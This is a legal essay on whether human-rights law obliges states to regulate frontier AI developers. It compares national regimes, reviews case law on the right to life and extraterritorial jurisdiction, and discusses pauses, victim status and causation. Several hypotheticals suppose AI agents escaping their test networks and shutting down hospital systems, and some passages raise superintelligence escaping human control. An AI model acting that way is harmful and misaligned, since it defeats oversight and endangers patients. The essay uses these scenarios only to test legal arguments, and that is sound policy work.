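California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to the human rights test. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The largest developers must publish how they handle such risks, but they write the safety rules themselves. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January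 2027, is similar and allows 72 hours for reporting.

At the national level, the United States relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies would police themselves. Under *Öneryıldız*, there must be a legal requirement, but a company can abandon the accord without breaking any law. The government could argue that due diligence is about reasonable results and that the accord may achieve them, but the legal requirement would still be missing.

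China's interim rules of 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can order a company to suspend a service. The assessments focus on unlawful and politically sensitive content, and the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has never ratified it, so a claimant there could not rely on Article 6 as a treaty obligation.

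Britain has no AI statute of this kind. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but cannot demand access to them before or after release (Mondaq, *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*). In a January 2026 debate, a peer complained that the government had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft law (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

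The table compares these regimes with what the framework duty would plausibly require of AI developers.

| Requirement | Legal basis | EU AI Act | California and New York | White House accord | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control before training or release | Case law for control in advance; extrapolation for training | Notification for the largest models; no licence | No approval needed; New York requires registration | No legal requirement | Assessment and filing before some public services start | None |
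| Security of models | Extrapolation | Legal duty to protect the largest models | Developers must publish their own security practices | Voluntary internal controls | General cybersecurity law | No duty specific to frontier models |
| Independent testing | Case law for finding faults; extrapolation for independence | Developers must test; the Commission can order its own evaluation | Developers assess their own models; outside testing is optional | Voluntary external auditor | Assessment mainly of content | Voluntary testing by AISI |
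| Continuing supervision and power to stop | Case law for supervision; a short step to a power to stop | The Commission can restrict or recall models on the market | Financial penalties, but no licence to revoke | No legal power to stop a model | Officials can suspend a public service | Regulators cannot block a release |
| Public information | Case law | Some information is public; much goes only to the Commission | Developers must publish safety frameworks | No legal requirement | Limited | No general duty |
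| Investigation and sanctions | Case law after deaths or danger to life; extrapolation for near misses | Incident reports and fines | Incident reports and fines | No legal sanctions | Penalties under several laws | General law only |

The EU's members are best placed to defend themselves against a claim that they breached the duty, if the authorities enforce the rules. Britain is the most exposed of the states that are bound by the European Convention and host major AI laboratories, because its expert testers have no legal powers. In the United States, the states that matter most for the industry, California and New York, have some rules, but these mainly require companies to disclose what they have decided to do.

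### The Joint Committee's report

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has criticised these gaps. On 14 September 2026, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee objected that existing laws apply mainly when somebody uses an AI system and largely do not regulate its designers. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose".

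The Human Rights Act, which gives effect to the European Convention in British law, does not fill the gap, because it binds public authorities, whereas private companies carry out nearly all AI development. The committee's proposals would fill most of it. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to AISI, which would gain statutory powers. High-risk systems would need prior approval, and the regulator could order a company to withdraw a system from the market, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

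In making these proposals, the committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy more than on the right to life, so its report is weak support for the claim that Britain is violating Article 2. It is better evidence that a state could adopt the missing measures without an impossible burden. The committee wanted obligations to rise with risk so that small companies would not bear unjustified costs.

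Not everyone thought a new law was necessary. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warned that a single regulator might lack the specialist knowledge to supervise fields as different as healthcare and legal services. They also pointed out that developers keep updating their products, so there is no final version to approve. This is a problem for a one-off licence but supports the case for continuing supervision.

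The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, but an article by Ludlam and colleagues dated three days later still described it as expected. Sobel criticised the government for a lack of urgency. He argued that a "wait and see" policy in such a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late, as TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported in Turkish.

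### Could the duty require a pause or a ban?

The committee proposed prohibitions as well as regulation. According to Mondaq, one would ban the development of very powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in every field), which might escape effective human control. Parliament would settle the details after a public consultation. A private member's bill on superintelligence was also before Parliament that autumn.

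International bodies have been more willing to stop particular uses of AI than its development. In July 2023 the campaign group Global Partners Digital (2023) regretted that the UN Human Rights Council had left out a recommendation to halt or ban AI systems whose applications are incompatible with human rights law. The following March the UN General Assembly asked states not to use, or to stop using, systems that cannot be operated in compliance with that law. Neither UN body's text required states to stop anyone from training a model.

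Still, the right to life could plausibly require a ban. A state can choose how to protect people, but the measure it chooses has to work. If engineers conclude that a reactor's containment is failing and nobody can repair it while the reactor runs, the state has to shut the reactor down. In the Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a peer made a similar argument about superintelligence. Ministers planned to regulate how people use AI, but the peer said that once a system is more intelligent than its regulator, people will have lost the ability to control it. If the peer is right, the state has to act during development, and a pause may be the only measure left.

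The argument needs two findings that no court has made. A judge would have to accept that a loss of control is a serious enough threat, although experts dispute whether it could happen. The judge would also have to find that testing, security and supervision could not reduce the threat to an acceptable level. In the decided cases, the courts required much less, and none ordered a state to close down an entire industry. Turkey should have installed gas pipes, and the Netherlands had to meet the lowest figure in a range that it had helped to endorse.

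The European Court gives governments extra discretion when they weigh a public danger or nuisance against economic benefits. In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow complained that night flights kept them awake. The Grand Chamber checked whether the government had carried out appropriate investigations and studies before it set the rules, but did not require complete data on every aspect. It found no violation of Article 8. Noise is less serious than a threat to life, so a court should review a decision about deadly risks more closely. Even so, *Hatton* suggests that a government could lawfully reject a pause if it had studied the danger and could explain why lesser measures were enough.

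Britain has given part of such an explanation. Responding for the government to a call for an international moratorium on superintelligence, a minister told the Lords in January 2026 that the best way to protect the country from future harms was to become a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). A court would probably leave that strategy to ministers. But leadership in AI is not in itself a safety measure, and the minister's answer would not explain why AISI cannot demand access to a model.

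A claimant would have a much better chance of obtaining a halt to a single model than a ban on the whole industry. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new agents repeatedly break out of their test environment and enter hospital networks. The developer tells the government, then carries on training because a rival is close behind. The government would know of a specific danger and could order the developer to stop until it had fixed the containment. That order would be far less burdensome than an industry-wide ban and would require only an ordinary supervisory power.

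### The lives AI might save

A pause could also lead to deaths by delaying the benefits of advanced AI. The government, answering a question in the Lords, cited improvements in healthcare and climate action among the technology's opportunities, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Human rights law gives less help than one might expect to patients who would die waiting for a drug that AI could have found sooner. In *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), people with terminal cancer wanted an experimental drug that no country had authorised. Bulgaria refused, and the European Court found no violation of the right to life. If a state may withhold a possible treatment from dying people until someone shows it is safe, it may presumably delay an AI model whose medical benefits are still hypothetical.

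Under *Hristozov*, the state may be cautious but need not be. A government could still decide that the likely benefits justify the risk, but it should count only the benefits that a particular rule would delay. For example, a ban on training more capable models would leave doctors free to use existing ones, and a testing requirement might delay a new model by a few months.

### Freedom of research and the right to science

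Voters and judges also need a way to weigh interests other than survival. In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Voeneky (2018) asked whether binding human rights could support a legitimate system for governing catastrophic risks from science and technology. She noted that earlier debates had left out human rights, and hoped to answer scientists who claimed that human society cannot define what it wants. Human rights law is a useful starting point partly because it protects both scientists and the people their work might endanger.

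Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliges states to respect the freedom that scientific research requires. States may limit these rights by law to promote the general welfare, if the limits are compatible with the nature of the rights. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

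In its General Comment No. 25 (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights supported the precautionary principle but warned that precaution should not prevent scientific progress that benefits humanity. In controversial cases, it wanted governments to make the risks public so that society could decide through open debate whether to accept them. This approach favours a reasoned public choice over an automatic ban, and it counts against a government that lets a few companies make the choice in private.

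A state could defend a limit on the largest training runs much more easily than a ban on publishing ideas about how to build more capable AI. The limit would affect a handful of companies and almost no university laboratories, while the ban would restrict far more people and also interfere with freedom of expression.

### The danger of coercive powers

Some human rights lawyers distrust duties to protect because governments can use them to justify repression. A right that people won as a defence against the state can give the state a reason to police them more heavily. In *Positive Obligations and Criminal Justice* (2012), Liora Lazarus examined whether duties to protect become duties to coerce.

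AI could make the problem worse. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what runs on them. They could now learn a good deal by visiting a few data centres. If cheaper hardware and better methods later allowed a small group to train a dangerous model in an ordinary building, enforcing the same limit would require much more intrusive surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explored the extreme case in which preventing mass destruction might require a government to monitor everyone continuously.

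The right to life does not authorise such measures by itself. The court said in *Osman* that police must respect suspects' rights even when trying to save a life, and any surveillance would also have to satisfy Article 8. A law confined to companies above a published size threshold, with warrants for inspections and an appeal to a judge, would be fairly easy to reconcile with those limits, but a general power to search the computers of anyone who studies AI would not be.

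## Is the duty owed to people in other countries?

Frontier AI developers are based in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, but their models might harm people anywhere. A person in Kenya cannot vote in either country, and she can invoke a state's duty to protect life only if she is within that state's jurisdiction.

Under human rights treaties, a state owes duties mainly to people on its own territory. Human rights bodies agree on some exceptions, such as when a state occupies foreign land or its agents hold a prisoner abroad. They disagree about cases where activity inside a state kills people abroad and none of the state's agents cross the border.

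Suppose a company in state A is testing AI agents. Some of them escape from its network and shut down the systems of a hospital in state B. Forty patients die. State A had received warnings about such escapes but had no rules on containing AI agents. The patients' relatives complain that state A failed to protect life.

### The Human Rights Committee: effects on life abroad

In paragraph 63 of General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee extends a state's duties to everyone over whose enjoyment of the right to life the state has "power or effective control". This includes people abroad whose right to life is affected by the state's "military or other activities" in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (Northeastern University School of Law, 2018) points out that the usual test was control over the person,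 not over the person's enjoyment of a right.

Paragraph 22 applies the same idea to companies. A state must ensure that activities taking place even partly on its territory are consistent with Article 6 if they have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives elsewhere.

The relatives have a good case under these paragraphs, because the agents went straight from state A to the hospital and state A knew that they might escape. The relatives' case would be harder if a criminal gang in state B had downloaded the model and used it to attack the hospital, because state A could then argue that the gang's decision made the effect indirect. The committee expects states to protect people at home from foreseeable crimes by private persons, but it added the word "direct" for people abroad.

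The UN Human Rights Committee considered companies' conduct abroad in *Yassin v. Canada* (2017). Residents of Bil'in, a Palestinian village in the West Bank, complained that two companies registered in Quebec had built and sold homes in an Israeli settlement on the village's land. They had sued the companies in Quebec, but Quebec's courts decided that Israeli courts were better placed to hear the case.

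Canada answered that the villagers had never been within its jurisdiction. It cited the commentary to the UN Guiding Principles, under which human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad. The committee disagreed in principle, accepting that a state must sometimes ensure that companies under its jurisdiction do not impair rights in other countries, particularly when the alleged violations are this serious.

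The committee still found the villagers' complaint inadmissible because the connection with Canada was too poorly substantiated. It lacked information about the Canadian rules that applied to the companies, Canada's capacity to regulate them, the companies' exact role in the construction, and what Canada could reasonably have known. The companies' president said they had registered in Quebec only for Israeli tax reasons and had no assets in Canada.

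Two committee members, Olivier de Frouville and Yadh Ben Achour, agreed with the result but thought the committee should have explained when people harmed abroad come within a state's jurisdiction. They proposed that this happens only if the state could in practice regulate the company and knew about the company's activities and their necessary and foreseeable consequences for human rights.

The relatives in the AI example could meet the first condition more easily than the villagers could, because a frontier AI developer has its staff, computers and money in the host state and carries out the dangerous activity there. The passage Canada cited concerns business conducted abroad, so it would not help state A much. The knowledge condition would be harder to meet, since a government could say that only the developer had seen signs that its agents might escape.

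Claimants have relied successfully on paragraph 63 in a case that did not involve a company. In October 2013 a boat carrying migrants sank in the Mediterranean outside Italian waters, and more than 200 people died. Passengers had telephoned the Italian rescue centre for help, and an Italian navy ship was nearby. In views published in 2021, the committee held that Italy's decisions had affected the passengers directly and foreseeably, and that Italy had violated their right to life. But Italian officials had dealt with the passengers themselves and already had duties under the law of the sea, whereas State A's officials may never have heard of the hospital.

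### The Inter-American Court: control over the source

Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights how far states' duties under the rights to life and personal integrity extend beyond their borders (Papantoniou, 2018). Colombia was concerned about the effects of large construction projects on the Caribbean Sea.

In *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 on the Environment and Human Rights* (2017), the court held that people abroad come within a state's jurisdiction if the state effectively controls the activity that causes the harm and there is a causal link between that activity and the violation of their rights. The state need not run the activity itself, because it is in a position to prevent harm from activities on its territory.

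This is the simplest test for the relatives. State A could have ordered the company to contain its agents, and investigators could trace the attack to the company's computers. The test also works if a gang misuses the model, but only for what state A failed to do before the release, because once the company publishes the model's weights, state A has no more control over them than anyone else.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child used the Inter-American test in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021). Sixteen children from several countries had complained that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were doing too little about climate change. The committee accepted that a state could have jurisdiction over children abroad harmed by emissions from its territory, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. It then rejected the complaints because the children had not first tried the national courts.

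Druzin and colleagues go too far in considering it clear, based on the Inter-American opinion and *Yassin*, that the duty covers any threat to life that originates in a state's territory, including one from AI. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was answering a question about environmental damage, although it listed the right to life among the rights that such damage can threaten. It also regarded jurisdiction over people abroad as exceptional. A court could reasonably extend the test of control and causation to software, since it makes as much sense there as for a polluted river. But no court has done so, and the European judges have rejected the test even for emissions.

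### The European Court: control over the person

In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people living in Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Portugal and many other European states had failed to protect them from climate change. Portugal had jurisdiction over them because they lived there. The Grand Chamber had to decide whether the other states did too.

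The judges agreed with the applicants that states have ultimate control over the sources of emissions on their territory, and that these emissions contribute to harm elsewhere. They also described climate change as "of a truly existential nature for humankind". But they refused to create a new ground of jurisdiction.

The applicants proposed that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad when it controls their interests protected by the European Convention. The European Court of Human Rights answered that the state must control the person, except under its case law on intentional killings by state agents. Otherwise, it reasoned, almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could bring a claim against any member state, and the Convention would become "a global climate-change treaty". The court considered the Inter-American opinion and *Sacchi*, but found that both relied on an idea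 of jurisdiction that its own case law had never recognised.

The hospital patients' relatives would therefore probably lose in Strasbourg. They would lose even if states A and B were Britain and France, because the court rejected the proposed test for harm within Europe as well as outside it. They also could not win by arguing that AI threatens humanity's survival, because the judges accepted a similar claim about climate change and still rejected the test.

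The best reply for claimants abroad is that the court's fear of unlimited claims applies less to frontier AI. The European Court of Human Rights stressed that emissions come from basic activities such as farming, heating and transport, and that their effects abroad are hard to trace. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and investigators might be able to identify the company whose AI agents attacked a hospital. This is a good reason for the court to treat AI differently. However, its rule about control over the person is general, so the court would have to change the law, not just distinguish a case about emissions. A commentary on Verfassungsblog describes the court's refusal in the emissions case as dismaying at first glance but predictable from earlier judgments.

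The relatives might have a narrower claim about the investigation. If state A opens its own criminal investigation into the deaths in state B, that may be enough to bring the relatives within its jurisdiction for this purpose. They could then complain that the investigation was inadequate, but not that state A had failed to prevent the deaths.

The judges in *Duarte Agostinho* also saw no gap in protection, because each state remains responsible for its share of the problem. This is partly true for AI. A British resident could bring a claim against Britain over a laboratory in London, and any resulting safety rules would protect French patients too. An AI model that could kill people everywhere also threatens people in the country where it was trained, who are within that country's jurisdiction.

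But that protection works only if somebody in the host state has a claim and wants to bring it. It also fails if the danger falls mainly abroad, for example because a company switches off a risky feature for customers at home and sells it everywhere else. Nobody can use the European Convention against the United States or China, which are not parties to it.

### The United States and China

The United States is a party to the ICCPR but rejects the committee's view of the treaty's scope. Under Article 2, a state owes duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". American governments have usually read "and" literally, so that a person must satisfy both conditions. In October 2017 the United States raised this objection to the draft of General Comment 36 and also opposed its proposed language on private actors. The committee kept its broad reading of Article 2.

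The treaty's history gives the American view some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, the US representative in the drafting, wanted the reference to territory so that her country would not have to legislate for people in the countries it was occupying after the Second World War. But in a 1981 case about a kidnapping by Uruguayan agents, the committee reasoned that a state should not be free to commit abroad the abuses it may not commit at home.

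Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, rejected the strict American reading in a 2010 memorandum. He concluded that the United States must respect the rights of people under its effective control abroad. But he thought the duty to *ensure* rights, which includes protecting people from private parties, applied only on American territory, because carrying it out elsewhere could conflict with another country's sovereignty.

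Even Koh's more generous view would therefore exclude the relatives' claim if state A were the United States. But his reason does not fit their case well, because the United States could protect patients abroad from a Californian company's agents by regulating the company in California, without exercising any authority in another country. The committee has the better argument on this point, although it cannot make the United States accept it.

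The Inter-American test would not bind the United States either, because it has signed but never ratified the American Convention.

China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, so Article 6 binds it only in Hong Kong and Macau, where the treaty continues to apply. A signatory should not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before deciding whether to ratify it, but it would be hard to derive a duty to regulate AI from that rule.

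Claimants could also rely on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which China ratified in 1992. Article 6 requires China to ensure children's survival and development "to the maximum extent possible". China's reservation to this article concerns family planning. If the Committee on the Rights of the Child was right about jurisdiction in *Sacchi*, China could owe duties to children abroad whom an AI model trained in China puts at risk. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

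### The customary right to life

If the right to life is part of customary law, as Druzin and colleagues argue, it binds all states, whichever treaties they have joined. Few lawyers would dispute that the negative obligation is customary. The Human Rights Committee included the ban on arbitrarily depriving people of their lives in its 1994 list of customary rules. The African Commission likewise describes the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life as customary.

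These statements concern killing by the state, but a claim about AI would have to rest on a positive obligation. Most states have accepted such obligations in treaties, and many have acted on them, but that does not prove they would consider themselves bound without a treaty. A claimant could probably show that customary law forbids a state from having a policy of tolerating murder on its territory. A customary duty to license or test a new technology would be much harder to prove.

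Customary international law would not avoid the dispute about jurisdiction either, because states that disagree about whether the ICCPR protects people abroad are unlikely to agree that custom does. A state can also be exempt from a customary rule if it has objected consistently since the rule was forming, and the United States could argue that it has done so.

### The duty to prevent transboundary harm

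States also owe duties to one another, and these do not depend on whether the people at risk are within any state's jurisdiction under a human rights treaty. In the example, state B would bring the claim instead of the patients' relatives.

An early case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. It found Canada responsible and set limits on how the smelter could operate.

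The International Court of Justice applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion in July 2025. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges advised unanimously that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. This duty also binds states that have not joined the climate treaties.

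How much diligence a state owes depends partly on the risk. The court considered how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. The standard also includes precaution, and the court expected states to assess risks and, where appropriate, to notify and consult others.

The most useful part of the court's advice for AI concerns private companies. A state may be responsible if it failed to exercise due diligence by not adopting the laws and regulations needed to limit a private company's emissions, but it isn't responsible for them merely because the company operates on its territory. The relatives' complaint against state A is close to this, with dangerous AI agents in place of emissions.

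But the court was discussing the environment, so a claimant would need older or broader authority for AI. *Corfu Channel* (1949) is the most promising. Two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and failed to warn the ships, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The judges relied on a state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

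The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm also cover harm to people and property, not only to the environment. They include activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and such activities need prior authorisation from the state of origin. These provisions seem well suited to frontier AI, but the articles are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". A leaking reactor meets that condition, and an AI agent that shuts down a ventilator may do so too. The condition is harder to apply to a model that gives someone abroad instructions for making a weapon.

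Governments disagree about whether the duty covers cyberattacks. France and the Netherlands accept that a state must act with due diligence when it knows someone is using its territory for such attacks. UN members have adopted similar wording only as a voluntary norm. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace.

State B would therefore have its strongest claim if state A learned that the agents were attacking the hospital and left them running. *Corfu Channel* covers that situation fairly well. A claim that state A should have licensed the company before it trained the agents would require a court to extend environmental law to software. The rule's purpose supports that extension, because people abroad are no safer when the danger reaches them through a network instead of a river.

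### Cooperation, and states without developers

The International Court of Justice also advised that states have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the climate. They do not have to conclude a particular treaty, but they must make genuine efforts to find effective forms of collective action.

An earlier dispute shows what such a duty can achieve. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused to stop the plant, but it ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks, monitor them, and work out measures to prevent pollution.

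A country with no frontier developer might hope for something similar on AI. It could ask the host state to warn it if a model can break into a certain kind of hospital system, and to share enough detail for its engineers to fix the fault. It would have a much weaker claim to the company's full test results, which could contain trade secrets and help attackers. The case law on cooperation, like that on prevention, is mainly environmental, so both requests would require extending it.

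States without developers also have duties. Under General Comment 36, they must protect people from foreign corporations operating on their territory and from other foreseeable threats. State B could not regulate a laboratory in state A, but it could require its hospitals to keep backup systems, test foreign software before buying it, and plan for a long power cut. If it did none of this despite clear warnings, the relatives might have a claim against state B as well. How much they could expect of state B would depend on what it could afford.

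Some of these countries have more influence over AI than they may admit, because they host data centres or make the machines and chips that developers need. The Human Rights Committee says a state's duty covers activities that take place even "in part" within the state, so a country whose data centre trains a model does not escape the duty simply because the company has its headquarters elsewhere. Selling chips is a more distant contribution. The committee notes that states must not aid or assist others in violating the right to life, but a government does not do so merely by allowing the export of ordinary computer chips that a developer might use recklessly. It would be much more likely to breach this rule if it approved a sale to a company that it knew was preparing an attack.

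## Who could bring a claim, and what could a court order?

A person who lives in a state that hosts a frontier AI developer is within its jurisdiction, but to challenge the state for doing too little about AI, she has to show that the failure affects her personally and that better regulation could have helped. She also has to find a tribunal with power over the state. As of December 2026, there is no known claim, complaint or request for an advisory opinion about a state's failure to protect life from frontier AI.

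The lawsuits closest to this kind of claim are against companies. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that in November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop five AI companies from developing new models. American states have so far appeared as claimants. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. British campaigners have written to the prime minister instead of suing. They complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, that the government still had not answered Parliament's human rights committee.

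### Victim status

The European Convention requires an applicant to be a victim and does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim that anybody may bring in the public interest. Suppose a nurse in Manchester reads about the attack on Hugging Face and fears that AI agents will one day shut down her own hospital. Her fear may be reasonable, but everyone in Britain who might need a hospital could make the same complaint.

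The European Court of Human Rights normally examines a violation only after it has happened, as it explained in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Somebody who fears a future violation can complain only in "highly exceptional circumstances", and needs convincing evidence that it is likely to affect them personally. The UN Human Rights Committee took a similar view in 1993, when it rejected a complaint from more than 6,500 Dutch citizens about the planned deployment of nuclear cruise missiles, because their lives were not under an imminent threat.

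Climate change also endangers everyone to some degree. The Strasbourg judges worried that people would use the courts to change general policy if anybody could complain about it, but that obvious failures of government might never come before a judge if almost nobody could. They therefore required an individual applicant both to be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and to have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

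The four Swiss women who applied in their own names did not meet these requirements, although they had described medical and other difficulties during heatwaves. The court thought that adaptation measures could relieve any relevant medical conditions, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Human Rights and Climate Change*.

Their association could proceed. It had to be lawfully established, to pursue the defence of human rights as a dedicated purpose, and to be genuinely qualified to represent people who faced specific threats from climate change. It did not have to show that any of its members qualified as victims. The association could therefore complain on behalf of more than 2,000 women about a danger that the four women could not complain about individually. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* (2026) calls this outcome paradoxical and too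 heavy a burden on individuals, who may have no suitable association to join.

Some of the court's reasons for the exception apply to AI. Climate cases are expensive and technically difficult, the harm may be irreversible, and an association can speak for people with little influence over today's decisions. But the judges confined the exception to the "specific context" of climate change, which governments have agreed to treat as a common concern of humankind. They also drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty under which most European states already let environmental groups go to court. People bringing claims about AI have neither an agreed finding about the danger nor a comparable treaty to cite.

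AI developers are as easy to identify as factories, so a government could also argue that the court's long-standing rules for factories are enough and no exception is needed. But under those rules the victims are usually people living nearby, and an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory can reach a hospital a thousand kilometres away as easily as one next door. The court has not had to deal with a risk that has an identifiable source, like a factory's pollution, but possible victims as widely spread as those of climate change.

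An association would probably have the best chance if it represented people who depend on a particular service, such as dialysis patients, whom a long power cut could kill within days. It could argue that they face a specific threat, as the older women did from heat. It is harder for anyone to qualify as a victim when a danger would kill more people, and nobody could form such an association around extinction because no group is more exposed to it than any other.

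Someone injured by an AI attack would not need the exception, because the court kept its ordinary rules for people complaining of a loss they have already suffered. In California, the nonprofits are trying to establish their own injury by pleading that AI dangers have forced them to divert resources from other work. That argument would not help in Strasbourg, where an association can represent people whose lives are at risk but cannot itself be a victim under Article 2.

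### People who are not yet born

Some advocates would prefer to sue on behalf of future generations, who cannot vote for safer policies. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, adopted by a group of legal experts in 2023, argue that human rights law contains no rule limiting rights to people alive today, and that states must therefore avoid conduct that foreseeably threatens the rights of later generations. The principles are not a treaty and do not bind any state.

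The usual objection to rights for future people is that a right needs a holder, and people who do not yet exist cannot hold one. Defenders of these rights can answer that if somebody buries a bomb with a timer set for 150 years, the people it kills will have a right to life when it explodes, even though none of them was alive when he buried it. He can therefore have a duty now because of rights that will exist later.

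That answer works for radioactive waste but not as well for extinction. The bomb's victims exist when it goes off, but if AI killed everyone in 2040, the people who would otherwise have been born in 2150 would never exist. Human rights law gives nobody a right to be born. The Maastricht Principles define future generations as those that do not yet exist "but will exist", which seems to exclude anyone extinction would prevent from existing. Their loss may be the worst thing about extinction, but it is hard to describe as a violation of their right to life.

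International bodies have been cautious about claims on behalf of future generations. In the Port Hope case about radioactive waste, the Human Rights Committee treated the complaint's reference to future generations as an expression of concern and left open whether anyone could complain for them. In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights said that states' legal obligations extend to people "currently alive". But it considered future generations relevant to whether judges should intervene, because politicians may put short-term interests first and the people who will bear the consequences have no say.

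In its *Neubauer* order of March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a climate law already violated the rights of the young people who challenged it, because of the restrictions they could face after 2030. The law set emissions targets up to 2030 but made little provision for the years after. Germany was on course to use up most of its remaining carbon budget by then, and the later cuts would have to be so drastic that they could restrict almost every kind of freedom. The court held that future generations do not yet have fundamental rights, so the ruling rested on the rights of the living complainants. It did not find that Germany had breached its duty to protect life and health.

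A claimant could try the same reasoning on AI. If a state lets developers publish dangerous models now, it may later have to monitor everyone's computer use, and today's twenty-year-olds would live under that surveillance. The argument has some force, but nobody can calculate how much freedom people will lose in 2045 because of a lax AI policy, whereas the German judges could work out how much of the carbon budget would be left.

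Most claims about AI do not have to rely on the rights of future generations. If the disaster might happen within twenty years, most of the people it would kill are already alive.

### Would regulation have made a difference?

The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state cannot evade its responsibility by pointing to other states. It was responding to Switzerland's argument about its small share of global emissions. A government could argue similarly that its own AI rules would change nothing, because a developer in another country would build the same system. An applicant also does not have to prove that the harm would not have happened "but for" the state's failure. It is enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm.

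Suppose five companies are developing equally capable AI agents, and only one of them is in Britain. Each has a 2% chance a year of letting its agents escape and cause deaths, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.6% a year. If Britain's rules removed the danger from its own company, the chance would fall to about 7.8%. About four-fifths of the danger would remain, but Britain would have reduced a risk to life by a worthwhile amount. On these assumptions, a claimant should pass the test.

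The claimant has a weaker case if the danger is misuse. If a British company refuses to help a criminal gang attack a power station, the gang may get the same help from one of the other four companies. Britain's rules then have a real prospect of preventing deaths only if the British company's model is better than the alternatives or the gang has trouble switching to another.

The claimant's case is weaker still if the five companies are racing towards a system that nobody can control, because stopping one might only mean that another finishes first. Likewise, a model that Britain does not allow may be built elsewhere. Carbon emissions are different, because each ton that Switzerland does not emit leaves less carbon dioxide in the air, whatever other countries do. The court also relied on a climate treaty under which each state has its own share of the work, and states have agreed on no such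 shares for AI. The claimant could answer that a delay would give governments time to negotiate, or that rules in one country might spread to others, but a judge would want evidence for either claim.

Causation is therefore easier to prove in claims about accidents than in claims about extinction, and in requests for testing and containment than in requests for a ban. The United States would find it harder than Britain to use this defence, because most of the leading developers are based there and would be subject to its rules.

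### Which tribunals are open?

The table covers the United States, China and Britain.

| Route | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual complaint to the Human Rights Committee | Closed; has not joined the Optional Protocol | Closed; has not ratified the ICCPR | Closed; has not joined the Optional Protocol |
| Complaint by another state under Article 41 of the ICCPR | Open, but cannot produce a binding ruling | Closed | Open, but cannot produce a binding ruling |
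| Regional human rights body | Petition to the Inter-American Commission; not binding | None | European Court of Human Rights; binding |
| National courts | Open, but they cannot apply the ICCPR directly | Courts do not strike down laws for violating rights | Open, but not for a failure to legislate |
| Advisory opinion | Possible without its consent; not binding | Possible without its consent; not binding | Possible without its consent; not binding |

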